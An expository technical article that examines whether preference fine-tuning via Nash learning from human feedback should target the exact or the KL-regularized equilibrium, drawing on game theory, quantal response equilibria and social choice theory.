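# Is the unregularized Nash equilibrium the right target for preference fine-tuning?

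## What are the two equilibria, and what is the dispute about?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a chat model. Developers start from a language model that already follows instructions, collect judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjust the model to produce the better kind more often. One family of methods treats this as a game the model plays against itself. Two copies of the model answer the same prompt, a separate model estimates which answer people would prefer, and training searches for a Nash equilibrium, which is a way of answering that no opponent can beat on average. Most of these methods also penalize each player for moving away from a fixed earlier model, usually the one that training started with. The penalty changes the game and therefore its equilibrium. Some researchers treat that change as a bias to remove, while others rely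 on it to protect against errors in the estimated preferences.

### From comparisons to a preference model

Each record in the data contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these records to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, much as the Elo system gives each chess player a rating. The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores into a predicted probability, σ(r(y) − r(y′)), that a person prefers response y to response y′, where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 100%.

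In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) dropped the scores. Their preference model takes the prompt and both responses together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. A developer can start from an ordinary language model, prompt it to pick the better of two answers, and train it on human choices with a cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the response the person chose. The only structural requirement is that the probabilities for the two orderings sum to 1, so 70% for y over y′ means 30% for y′ over y.

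The extra freedom matters when preferences run in a circle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses, here A, B and C:

| Person | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each person has a consistent ranking, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. There is also no response that beats every other one by majority (a Condorcet winner, in voting theory), because each of the three loses to one of the others by 2/3 to 1/3. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) note in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a cycle like this can rule out both a Condorcet winner and any consistent scalar reward.

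Psychologists have long studied how often real preferences cycle, but the case for preference models does not depend on that question alone. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting model on the same comparisons. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers. When both started from LLaMA3-8B, the preference model reached 94.8% accuracy on reasoning and the reward model 87.8%. Their accuracies on chat and safety were within two points of each other. The pairwise format therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy, though RewardBench does not test for cyclic preferences.

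### The game and its equilibrium

A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is a *policy*, written π. The win rate of π over another policy π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the average preference probability when one draws a prompt and then one response from each policy. In the preference game one player chooses π to make this number as large as possible, and the other chooses π′ to make it as small as possible. The first player therefore wants the policy that solves

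max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The two players' win rates always add up to one, and both choose from the same set of policies, so neither has an advantage. The highest win rate a player can guarantee against every policy is therefore exactly 50%. When both players use a policy with this guarantee, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

In the example with three people, a policy that always answers A loses two times in three to one that always answers C. Its *exploitability*, the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half, is 1/6. Suppose instead that a policy draws A, B and C with equal probability. An opponent who always answers A scores 1/2 against A, 2/3 against B and 1/3 against C, for an average of 1/2. Opponents who always answer B or always answer C also average 1/2. No opponent can beat the even mixture more than half the time,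 so it is the equilibrium, even though the preferences form a cycle.

A training run only approximates an equilibrium. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, one method of this family, on two open-weight models. They point out that the theoretical guarantees do not carry over to the method's practical version, which uses finite samples and keeps a single checkpoint.

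### True and learned preferences

The guarantee also depends on which preferences define the game. The true preferences, P*, give the actual probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. The learned preferences, P̂, are the preference model's estimate of P* from a finite set of comparisons. The definition guarantees that an equilibrium of P̂ wins at least half the time according to P̂, but not according to P*.

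With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the distinction would disappear. Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting preference model then equals P* on every pair that the data can contain, whichever policies produced the responses. By contrast, when the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward scores depend on the mix of responses in the data. Munos and colleagues add that with finite data, the quality of the preference model's estimate for a pair depends on how many comparisons in the data are close to that pair.

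Training changes the policy, which may then produce responses of a length, format or style that hardly occurs in the comparisons, where P̂ has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this problem as distribution shift and notes that a reward model may pick up length as a predictor of preference. A policy can then improve its score by padding its responses. This is an example of *overoptimization*, in which the learned score keeps rising while quality by true preferences stalls or falls. Ye and colleagues describe how it occurs in the preference game. If one fits P̂ to a fixed dataset and then solves for its equilibrium, heavy optimization drives the policy toward responses for which P̂'s estimates are unreliable, and the resulting policy can score well under P̂ but do worse under P*.

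The errors can occur on ordinary responses. *S-SPPO* (2026) attributes a breakdown of self-play training to preference models that assign a high win probability to one of two responses with practically the same meaning. Self-play is likely to produce many such pairs because both responses come from the same policy, and training then fits the policy to noise in the preference model's judgments.

### The KL penalty and Munos and colleagues' reasons for it

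The usual remedy is to keep the policy near a *reference policy*, written μ. This is a fixed model, in most cases the one that supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. For one prompt,

KL(π‖μ) = the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ seldom gives. The *KL penalty* subtracts τ times this divergence from a player's payoff, where τ is the strength of the penalty. If a policy always gives a single response that μ gives with probability 1%, its divergence is log 100, about 4.6. At τ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. Payoffs in this game are win probabilities, so this is nearly as much as the policy could gain by going from winning half its comparisons to winning all of them.

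Munos and colleagues apply the penalty to both players. Player one's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ),

so that each player pays for its own distance and collects what the opponent pays. The payoffs still add up to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for a given τ, whereas the game without the penalty can have many: if people are indifferent between two responses and no others are available, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

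Below, the *exact equilibrium* is an equilibrium of the game without a penalty, and the *regularized equilibrium* is the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The penalty changes the guarantee. Rearranging the payoff shows that the regularized equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy that is no farther from μ than it is. A policy farther from μ may beat it, but by a margin of at most τ times the difference in their divergences from μ.

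Munos and colleagues give two reasons to accept the weaker guarantee. The first is that the preference model may be more accurate for responses like those of the reference policy, for instance because that policy generated the data. The second is that in some situations the solution has to stay close to a known safe policy. A perfect preference model would remove the first reason, which concerns the gap between P̂ and P*, but not the second, which rests on properties of μ that a comparison of two responses may never have measured.

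Ye and colleagues argue similarly. They say the preference model is only "locally accurate", add that human labellers make mistakes and may not represent the population, and interpret the strength of the penalty as a measure of how much one trusts the preferences in the game.

### Three candidate targets

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once three policies have separate names:

- the exact equilibrium of P*, which no one can compute, because no one has P*;
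- the exact equilibrium of P̂, which a method without a lasting penalty aims at;
- the regularized equilibrium of P̂, which a method with a fixed reference policy and a fixed τ aims at.

The literature often conflates P* and P̂. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object that earlier methods converge to the equilibrium of a regularized game and so fail to reflect true human preferences. But they define their "original game" on a preference model trained on annotated pairs. Their method therefore approaches the exact equilibrium of P̂, and their objection holds as stated only if P̂ is close to P*.

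Those who call the shift a defect argue that the preference model is the best available account of what people want, and that a permanent penalty for moving away from an older model carries some of that model's behavior into the solution. They think a method should converge to the exact equilibrium of P̂ and use any penalty only to help it get there.

Those who call the penalty a safeguard argue that P̂ is reliable only where there are many comparisons, and that searching for a policy that is unbeatable under P̂ also favors policies that exploit its errors. They therefore want to keep the penalty in the target, as in *RSPO* (2025), which describes regularization toward the reference policy as "crucial for mitigating over-optimization".

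If both sides want the exact equilibrium of P*, they disagree about how to approximate it. When P̂ equals P*, the exact equilibrium of P̂ is the right answer, and a penalty can only leave the policy there or move it away. When P̂ is badly wrong about responses that μ rarely gives, its exact equilibrium may consist largely of those responses. The regularized equilibrium may well be closer to the exact equilibrium of P* in that case, even though the penalty shifts it. Evidence from ordinary reward models gives some initial support to the view that the penalty is a safeguard. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a standard learned reward did much better with the KL penalty than without it.

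But the penalty depends only on distance from μ, so it helps only to the extent that the errors of P̂ grow with that distance. This is plausible when μ generated the responses that people compared. It is less obvious for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which Tsai and colleagues used for their prompts. Its responses come from seventeen models, including GPT-4 and Bard, and GPT-4 rated them. A preference model trained on such data may be accurate on responses that a given reference policy rarely produces. It also learns GPT-4's preferences, and staying near μ does not correct those.

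The exact equilibrium of P* may itself be the wrong target. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to the averaging in the win rate, because a policy that wins often but occasionally produces something catastrophic can have the same average as one that never does. They keep the KL penalty and change how the game counts losses, which suggests that they do not regard closeness to μ as enough on its own. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) judges policies by average utility instead of win rate. A response that 51% of people like slightly better and 49% detest wins the comparison but lowers average utility. The paper shows that, apart from sampling error, the regularized equilibrium achieves at least a certain fraction of the best average utility attainable by any policy no farther from μ. Since this guarantee covers every penalty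 strength, including zero, it does not by itself favour a positive τ.

Other researchers make closeness to μ part of the goal. Tiapkin and colleagues say the aim of fine-tuning is to match preferences while staying near a fixed reference policy, and Ye and colleagues include the penalty in a game on P* itself. Neither group targets the exact equilibrium of P*, and a more accurate preference model would not change that.

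## What does the KL penalty do to the equilibrium?

Both sides of this dispute make assumptions about how far the KL penalty moves the equilibrium and in which direction. A short calculation answers both questions for any preference probabilities. Below, P stands for whichever preferences define the game (in practice P̂), and "exact equilibrium" means an exact equilibrium of that same P. The calculation treats one prompt at a time and assumes a finite number of possible responses, each with nonzero probability under μ, and a policy that can assign them any probabilities. A neural network only approximates such a policy.

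### The fixed point

Suppose the opponent's policy π′ is fixed. Player one then chooses π to maximize

Σ π(y) P(y ≻ π′) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where P(y ≻ π′) is the win rate of the single response y against π′. The opponent's penalty also enters the payoff, but player one cannot affect it. Now build a policy q by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the win rate:

q(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ) / Z,

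where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for log μ(y) and substituting the result into player one's payoff gives

τ log Z − τ KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best reply to π′.

In equilibrium each policy is the best reply to the other. The game is symmetric and has only one equilibrium, so both players must use the same policy. (Otherwise swapping their policies would give a second equilibrium.) Setting π′ equal to π gives the fixed point:

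π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) write the same condition in logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. The equilibrium logit of a response is its reference logit plus 1/τ times its win rate against the equilibrium.

For any two responses, the formula multiplies the odds under μ by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in their win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 on a summarization task and settled on 0.008, where the limit is about 10^54. A penalty that small can still keep a response rare if μ almost never gives it, but it hardly restrains the choice between two responses that μ gives regularly. If μ gives a response no probability at all,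 the equilibrium gives it none either, whatever the value of τ. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives from its own version of the fixed point that the equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as μ.

Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty has a similar solution, μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, with the reward score in place of the win rate. The scores are known in advance, so the formula gives the policy directly. In the game, the win rate depends on π, so π appears on both sides of the equation and one has to solve for it.

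The same τ also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy in the game than in RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses whose scores differ by d have win rates that differ by at most d/4 against any opponent, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. The game therefore needs a τ at most a quarter as large to shift the odds between the two responses as much as RLHF does. Consistent with this, Munos and colleagues selected 0.05 for their RLHF baseline and 0.008 for the game in separate searches.

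The penalty can also force a developer to choose between average score and win rate, even when preferences do not cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2. Without restrictions, always giving the second response is best by both measures. If the policy must give the first response twice as much probability as the second, which a strong penalty can approximately enforce, the highest average score comes from giving the first response two times in three and the second one time in three. But always giving the third response narrowly beats this mixture, with a win rate of 50/99.

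### How badly can an opponent beat it?

Taking logarithms of the fixed point and rearranging gives

P(y ≻ π) = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z.

Average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes the win rate of π against itself, which is 1/2. The right side becomes τ KL(π‖μ) + τ log Z. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original removes Z:

P(y ≻ π) = 1/2 + τ [log(π(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π‖μ)].

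This equation is exact. It implies that a response beats the regularized equilibrium π exactly when its log-probability under π exceeds its log-probability under μ by more than the average for responses drawn from π.

Since π(y) is at most 1, it follows that

P(y ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + τ [log(1/μ(y)) − KL(π‖μ)].

An opponent's win rate is the average of its responses' win rates, so no opponent does better than one that always gives the response with the highest win rate. The exploitability of the regularized equilibrium is therefore at most τ times the bracketed term, evaluated at the response least likely under μ.

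### Which exact equilibrium does it approach?

Let π\* be any exact equilibrium. Averaging the exact equation over responses drawn from π\* gives

P(π\* ≻ π) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π\*‖μ) − KL(π\*‖π) − KL(π‖μ)].

An exact equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy, so the bracket cannot be negative. Hence

KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(π\*‖μ) − KL(π\*‖π).

For every τ, the regularized equilibrium is therefore no farther from μ than any exact equilibrium. The same method shows that weakening the penalty moves the equilibrium farther from μ, unless the policy stays the same. To show this, we take the equilibria at two penalty strengths, write the equation for each one playing against the other, and add the two equations. The win rates sum to one, and the result follows from the remaining terms.

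As τ goes to zero, the regularized equilibrium approaches the exact equilibrium nearest to μ in KL divergence. Each log(1/μ(y)) is fixed, so the bound on exploitability also goes to zero, and any policy that the regularized equilibria approach must be an exact equilibrium. By the distance result, this policy is no farther from μ than any other exact equilibrium. Only one exact equilibrium can be nearest, because a mixture of two exact equilibria is also an exact equilibrium and, since the KL divergence is strictly convex, an even mixture of two equally distant ones would be closer to μ than either.

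The KL penalty can select among several exact equilibria, although Wang and colleagues describe the exact equilibrium as unique. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and everyone prefers both to a third answer, C. Every mixture of A and B is then an exact equilibrium. If μ gives A 60%, B 20% and C 20%, the regularized equilibrium keeps A and B at three to one for every τ, because their win rates are always equal. As τ goes to zero, it approaches 75% A and 25% B. Many prompts have answers that differ only in wording, and for those μ determines the mixture even as the penalty vanishes.

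### Rock-paper-scissors

Take three responses, rock, paper and scissors, with the usual rules and certain wins: everyone prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. Let the reference policy favour rock, with μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Against a policy that plays the three with probabilities r, p and s, the win rates are

- rock: 1/2 + (s − p)/2
- paper: 1/2 + (r − s)/2
- scissors: 1/2 + (p − r)/2

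The only policy against which none of these exceeds 1/2 has r = p = s, so the exact equilibrium is uniform.

At τ = 1, the regularized equilibrium is about (0.782, 0.144, 0.074). The win rates against it are 0.465 for rock, 0.854 for paper and 0.181 for scissors. Multiplying each action's reference probability by the exponential of its win rate gives 1.273, 0.235 and 0.120. Dividing these by their sum, 1.628, gives the same policy, which confirms the equilibrium.

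At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy is about (0.387, 0.424, 0.189). The win rates against it are now 0.3823, 0.5993 and 0.5183. Dividing each by 0.1, taking exponentials and multiplying by μ gives 36.6, 40.1 and 17.8. Dividing these by their sum, 94.5, again returns the policy.

The table adds the reference policy, a weaker penalty and the exact equilibrium. Always playing paper is the best reply to each regularized equilibrium in the table.

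| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL from μ | Win rate of always-paper | Upper bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference μ | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 85.0% | |
| τ = 1 | 0.782 | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.013 | 85.4% | above 100% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.424 | 0.189 | 0.451 | 59.9% | 68.5% |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.347 | 0.319 | 0.510 | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| Exact equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.511 | 50.0% | |

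As the penalty weakens, the solution moves farther from μ, but never farther than the exact equilibrium is. Wang and colleagues also observe that a stronger penalty moves the solution farther from the exact equilibrium.

Exploitability, however, does not fall steadily as τ decreases. At τ = 1 the regularized equilibrium is slightly easier to beat than μ. Scissors does badly against a policy that mostly plays rock, so the equilibrium plays it less often than μ does. This leaves the equilibrium more vulnerable to paper, which only scissors beats. With a strong penalty, the equilibrium can therefore move away from μ without becoming harder for the best opponent to beat.

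At τ = 1, we can find the equilibrium policy by starting from μ and applying the formula until the policy stops changing. At τ = 0.1 this fails because each step overshoots, and the policy circles the equilibrium without reaching it. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm instead moves the logits only part of the way toward the formula's output at each step.

### Why the bound says little about long texts

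With three responses, log(1/μ(y)) is at most log 10, or about 2.3. For text it can be much larger, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If μ gives every token of a 200-token response a probability of 50%, log(1/μ(y)) is 139. Multiplying this by Munos and colleagues' τ of 0.008 gives 1.1. Exploitability cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound is uninformative unless the equilibrium is very far from μ.

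A theorem by Zhou and colleagues shows the same effect of the penalty. With a uniform reference policy, they ask how small τ must be for the regularized solution to be an approximate equilibrium of the game without the penalty. They measure the error by the duality gap, which in this game is twice the exploitability. For a gap of at most ε, they set τ to ε/(4 log N), where N is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, log N is about 1,080. A gap of 0.1 then gives a τ of roughly 0.00002, several hundred times smaller than the value that Munos and colleagues used.

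The regularized equilibrium may still be hard to beat. The bound is loose because its derivation replaces π(y) with 1, while for a long text π(y) is usually tiny too. The bound also allows for an opponent that always gives the same exact text, which no ordinary chat model does.

The guarantee is tighter against more realistic opponents. Suppose μ writes in a certain style, for instance with bulleted lists, in one response out of 1,000. An opponent that always uses that style but otherwise chooses as μ does has a KL divergence from μ of log 1,000, or 6.9, however long the responses are. Substituting that divergence for log(1/μ(y)) shows that the opponent wins at most 55.5% of the time at τ = 0.008. An opponent that also picks the best answers within the style is farther from μ and may win more often. The guarantee is therefore much stronger against broad changes of style than against a search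 for one exceptional text.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists studied this kind of equilibrium long before anyone applied it to language models. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) uses it to describe how people play games in laboratory experiments. A Nash equilibrium assumes that players never make an inferior choice, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they sometimes do, though they choose better options more often than worse ones and expect the same of everyone else.

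*Doing statistical game theory* reworks examples from their paper, including asymmetric matching pennies, which illustrates the difference. One player wins when two coins match, the other wins when they differ, and one kind of match pays more. In a Nash equilibrium, each player mixes so as to keep the opponent indifferent, so raising the matching player's prize for two heads does not change how often that player chooses heads. In a quantal response equilibrium, players' own prizes do affect their choices.

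In the logit version, which is the most common, choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of expected payoff divided by a noise parameter. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) explains that such players act as if they were maximizing payoff plus a bonus for entropy, or spreading their choices. A KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy has the same effect, because the divergence from a uniform policy is a constant minus the entropy. The logit version is the special case of the fixed point in which μ is uniform. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the logit equilibrium for a small counting game. With a noise parameter of 0.03, the equilibrium is close to optimal play, and with 1.0, choices are noticeably more spread out.

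Both Zhou and colleagues and Horwitz and colleagues use the name for any reference policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) studies a closely related game, in which each player incurs a KL penalty for leaving an anchor policy. Horwitz and colleagues say that every algorithm for the preference game targets the fixed point. That claim is too broad, because Wang and colleagues' method solves a series of KL-regularized games with changing reference policies to reach an exact equilibrium.

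The two uses of the formula have different purposes. McKelvey and Palfrey use the parameter to measure people's errors, and estimate it from data. In preference fine-tuning, the developer chooses τ, and the equilibrium departs from exact play because the developer wants it to or because the penalty makes the solution easier to compute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions both modelling human behavior and designing algorithms that converge to a unique equilibrium.

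McKelvey and Palfrey also found a similar selection result. In almost all games, the logit equilibrium selects a single Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behavior in any game. The choice of reference policy μ allows similar freedom in the preference game. Any policy π that gives every response some probability is the regularized equilibrium for the reference proportional to π(y) exp(−P(y ≻ π)/τ). In rock-paper-scissors at τ = 0.1, for example, a reference that plays scissors 80% of the time, rock 19% and paper less than 0.1% has an equilibrium that plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. Always playing paper beats that equilibrium policy 85% of the time. So the fact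 that a policy is a regularized equilibrium is not a reason to prefer it unless there is a good case for the μ and τ that produce it.

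## Why do some researchers call the shift a defect?

Wang and colleagues object that the regularized equilibrium fails to reflect people's preferences, but they also explain why earlier methods used it anyway. Ordinary self-play training tends to circle the exact equilibrium without settling on it, and only the average of all the policies produced during training approaches it. Using that average would mean storing and running many copies of a language model. The regularization penalty avoids this by making training settle on a single policy.

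The objection assumes that the exact equilibrium represents preferences well. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption using social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They credit the argument to Gokul Swamy and colleagues, who proposed the same solution in 2024 under the name "minimax winner". To assess the argument, suppose for now that the true preferences P* define the game.

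### The exact equilibrium as a maximal lottery

Imagine an election in which voters compare candidates two at a time and the outcome may be a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning. Let M(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is a *maximal lottery* if, for every lottery q,

Σ p(a) q(b) M(a, b) ≥ 0.

If one candidate comes from p and another from q, on average at least as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second.

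In preference fine-tuning, the candidates are responses to a prompt. If there are N people and none is indifferent, then P(a ≻ b) = 1/2 + M(a, b)/(2N). The condition above therefore means that p wins at least half the time against every q, which is the definition of an exact equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence and extends it to people who are indifferent, if they choose at random. Annotators who tend to pick whichever response comes first would violate this condition, so the order of the two responses has to be random.

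Because of this equivalence, existing theory about maximal lotteries also applies to the preference game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies a version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a fair rule. Arrow had shown that no ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of his conditions.

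### Majority winners and cycles

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the majority winner, or Condorcet winner.

The exact equilibrium always answers blue. If a policy sometimes gives another colour, an opponent that always answers blue ties when the policy answers blue and wins three times in five when the policy does not. With ties counted as half a win, the opponent wins more than half the time, so the policy cannot be an equilibrium.

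A reward model can get this example wrong. When the data cover all pairs equally, its Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by how many comparisons they win, which is the Borda rule in voting theory. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, blue would win instead.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. Standard RLHF learned to answer red almost every time, but switched to blue when the researchers removed green. Swamy and colleagues' self-play method answered blue in both cases. For a population whose preferences formed a cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on an arbitrary colour. With three possible answers and hundreds of comparisons for each pair, P̂ can hardly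 differ much from P*. The experiment therefore tests the two rules but doesn't show how well either works when preferences are hard to learn.

Even when preferences cycle, some responses may be clearly worse than others. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the Smith set contains A, B and C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that the exact equilibrium never gives a response outside the Smith set, assuming that no two responses tie. If a policy sometimes gave D, an opponent could copy it but draw again whenever D came up. That opponent would break even against A, B and C and win more than half the time against D, so the policy could not be an equilibrium. The regularized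 equilibrium, by contrast, gives D some probability whenever μ does, although the probability may be tiny.

Liu and colleagues also show that, as the penalty vanishes, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when there is no majority winner. The model then varies its answers only when people disagree in a way that no single answer can settle. With a fixed penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses even when there is a majority winner, so the variety may come from μ instead.

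How often a majority winner exists depends on the population of labellers. Liu and colleagues analyse a model in which each labeller draws a ranking of n responses at random, with some rankings more likely than others. The probability of a majority winner falls roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and approaches 1/n with many. They conclude that the game can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization. But under their assumptions, every labeller has at least a fixed chance of ranking any bad response above any good one. On a prompt with one correct answer, labellers probably agree much more than that, so a majority winner is likely.

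### Duplicate answers, and how the penalty can reverse a majority

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and having more phrasings should not give an answer an advantage. Maximal lotteries meet this requirement, which social choice theorists call clone consistency. If A in the three-person cycle from the first section has two wordings that everyone considers equally good, a policy that gives each of the four texts a probability of 25% puts half its probability on A, and an opponent who always answers C beats it 54% of the time. The exact equilibrium gives the two wordings of A a combined probability of one third, so B and C each keep the one third they had before.

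A penalty toward μ can violate both this requirement and majority rule in the same example. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. The exact equilibrium gives A however many wordings B has. When there are only two answers, A's win rate exceeds B's by the same amount against every policy. That amount is A's share of the vote minus one half, which here is 0.1. The fixed point from the previous section then implies that the regularized equilibrium multiplies the odds that μ gives A against B by e^(0.1/τ).

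Suppose μ spreads its probability evenly over the available texts. If answers A and B have one wording each, μ gives A 50% of the time. If B has nine wordings and A still has one, μ gives A only 10% of the time.

| Share of people who prefer A | Wordings of B | τ | A under μ | A in the regularized equilibrium | A in the exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 73% | 100% |
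| 60% | 9 | 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 100% |
| 60% | 9 | 0.008 | 10% | 99.997% | 100% |
| 51% | 9 | 0.008 | 10% | 28% | 100% |

At τ = 0.1, the extra wordings of B outweigh the majority's preference for A, so the model answers B more than three times in four and loses 58% of the time to an opponent who always answers A. At τ = 0.008, the strength that Munos and colleagues chose, a 60% majority easily outweighs the reference policy, but a 51% majority is not enough.

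The reversal depends on how much probability μ assigns to the duplicates. If the nine wordings of B had shared the 50% that μ gave to the single wording, the regularized equilibrium would still give A 73% of the time. But a language model need not divide probability this way. Its probabilities reflect how often each kind of answer occurred in its training text, so an answer that many people have written in many ways may well start with a higher total probability.

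### Average utility

A majority vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* examines how much this can reduce average utility. In its model, each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest and with unlimited data.

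For the exact equilibrium, the distortion is at most

(β/2) (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The proof compares the exact equilibrium π with the policy π° that has the highest average utility. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Bounding the logistic function by a linear one gives

P(π ≻ π°) − 1/2 ≤ β (U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π°)).

The exact equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy, so the left side cannot be negative. Therefore, U(π°)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound above.

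When each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no voting rule can guarantee a lower distortion. The proof uses a small minority who value one response very highly and a majority who slightly prefer any other. The group sizes make every pairwise vote exactly even, so the comparisons contain no information about which response has the highest average utility.

With a KL penalty, the ratio is the same, but the comparison covers only policies no farther from μ than the regularized equilibrium. Weakening the penalty can only widen that set. Suppose the best policy overall has an average utility of 0.8, and the best one within the allowed distance has 0.3. At β = 5, the guaranteed average utility is then about 0.32 without the penalty and 0.12 with it. The worst-case guarantee therefore favours the exact equilibrium, but the regularized equilibrium may still have the higher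 average utility for a particular population.

A limit on the distance from μ does more damage to standard RLHF than to the preference game. RLHF's distortion grows at most with the square of β without the limit, but can grow exponentially with it. In the example in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, the data mostly compare two responses with a third that μ almost never gives. The reward scores then fit those comparisons well but can rank the first two responses wrongly, and the limit leaves only the choice between those two. The preference game avoids this problem with or without the limit. The distortion results are therefore a stronger argument for replacing RLHF with the game than for removing the penalty from the game.

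### Who chose the reference policy?

Some researchers also question the shift's legitimacy, because annotators compared the responses but nobody voted on the habits of the reference policy. Those habits come from the text its developers used for pretraining and the demonstrations they chose for supervised fine-tuning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise this objection against RLHF, arguing that a KL penalty leaves the policy somewhere between what the comparisons favour and a pretrained model that "lacks alignment guarantees". The penalty does reduce RLHF's tendency to settle on one arbitrary answer when preferences cycle, but it does so by holding the model closer to a policy that may be badly aligned.

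The same objection applies to the preference game, and the fixed point shows how much weight μ gets against the annotators. Suppose μ gives B k times as often as A. The regularized equilibrium then gives A more often than B only if the share of people who prefer A exceeds

1/2 + τ log k.

If μ favours B by nine to one, A needs more than 72% of the vote at τ = 0.1 and 51.8% at τ = 0.008. If μ favours B by a million to one, A needs 61% at τ = 0.008, and even a unanimous vote is not enough at τ = 0.1. By choosing τ, the developer therefore sets how large a majority it takes to change one of the model's habits, without any input from the annotators.

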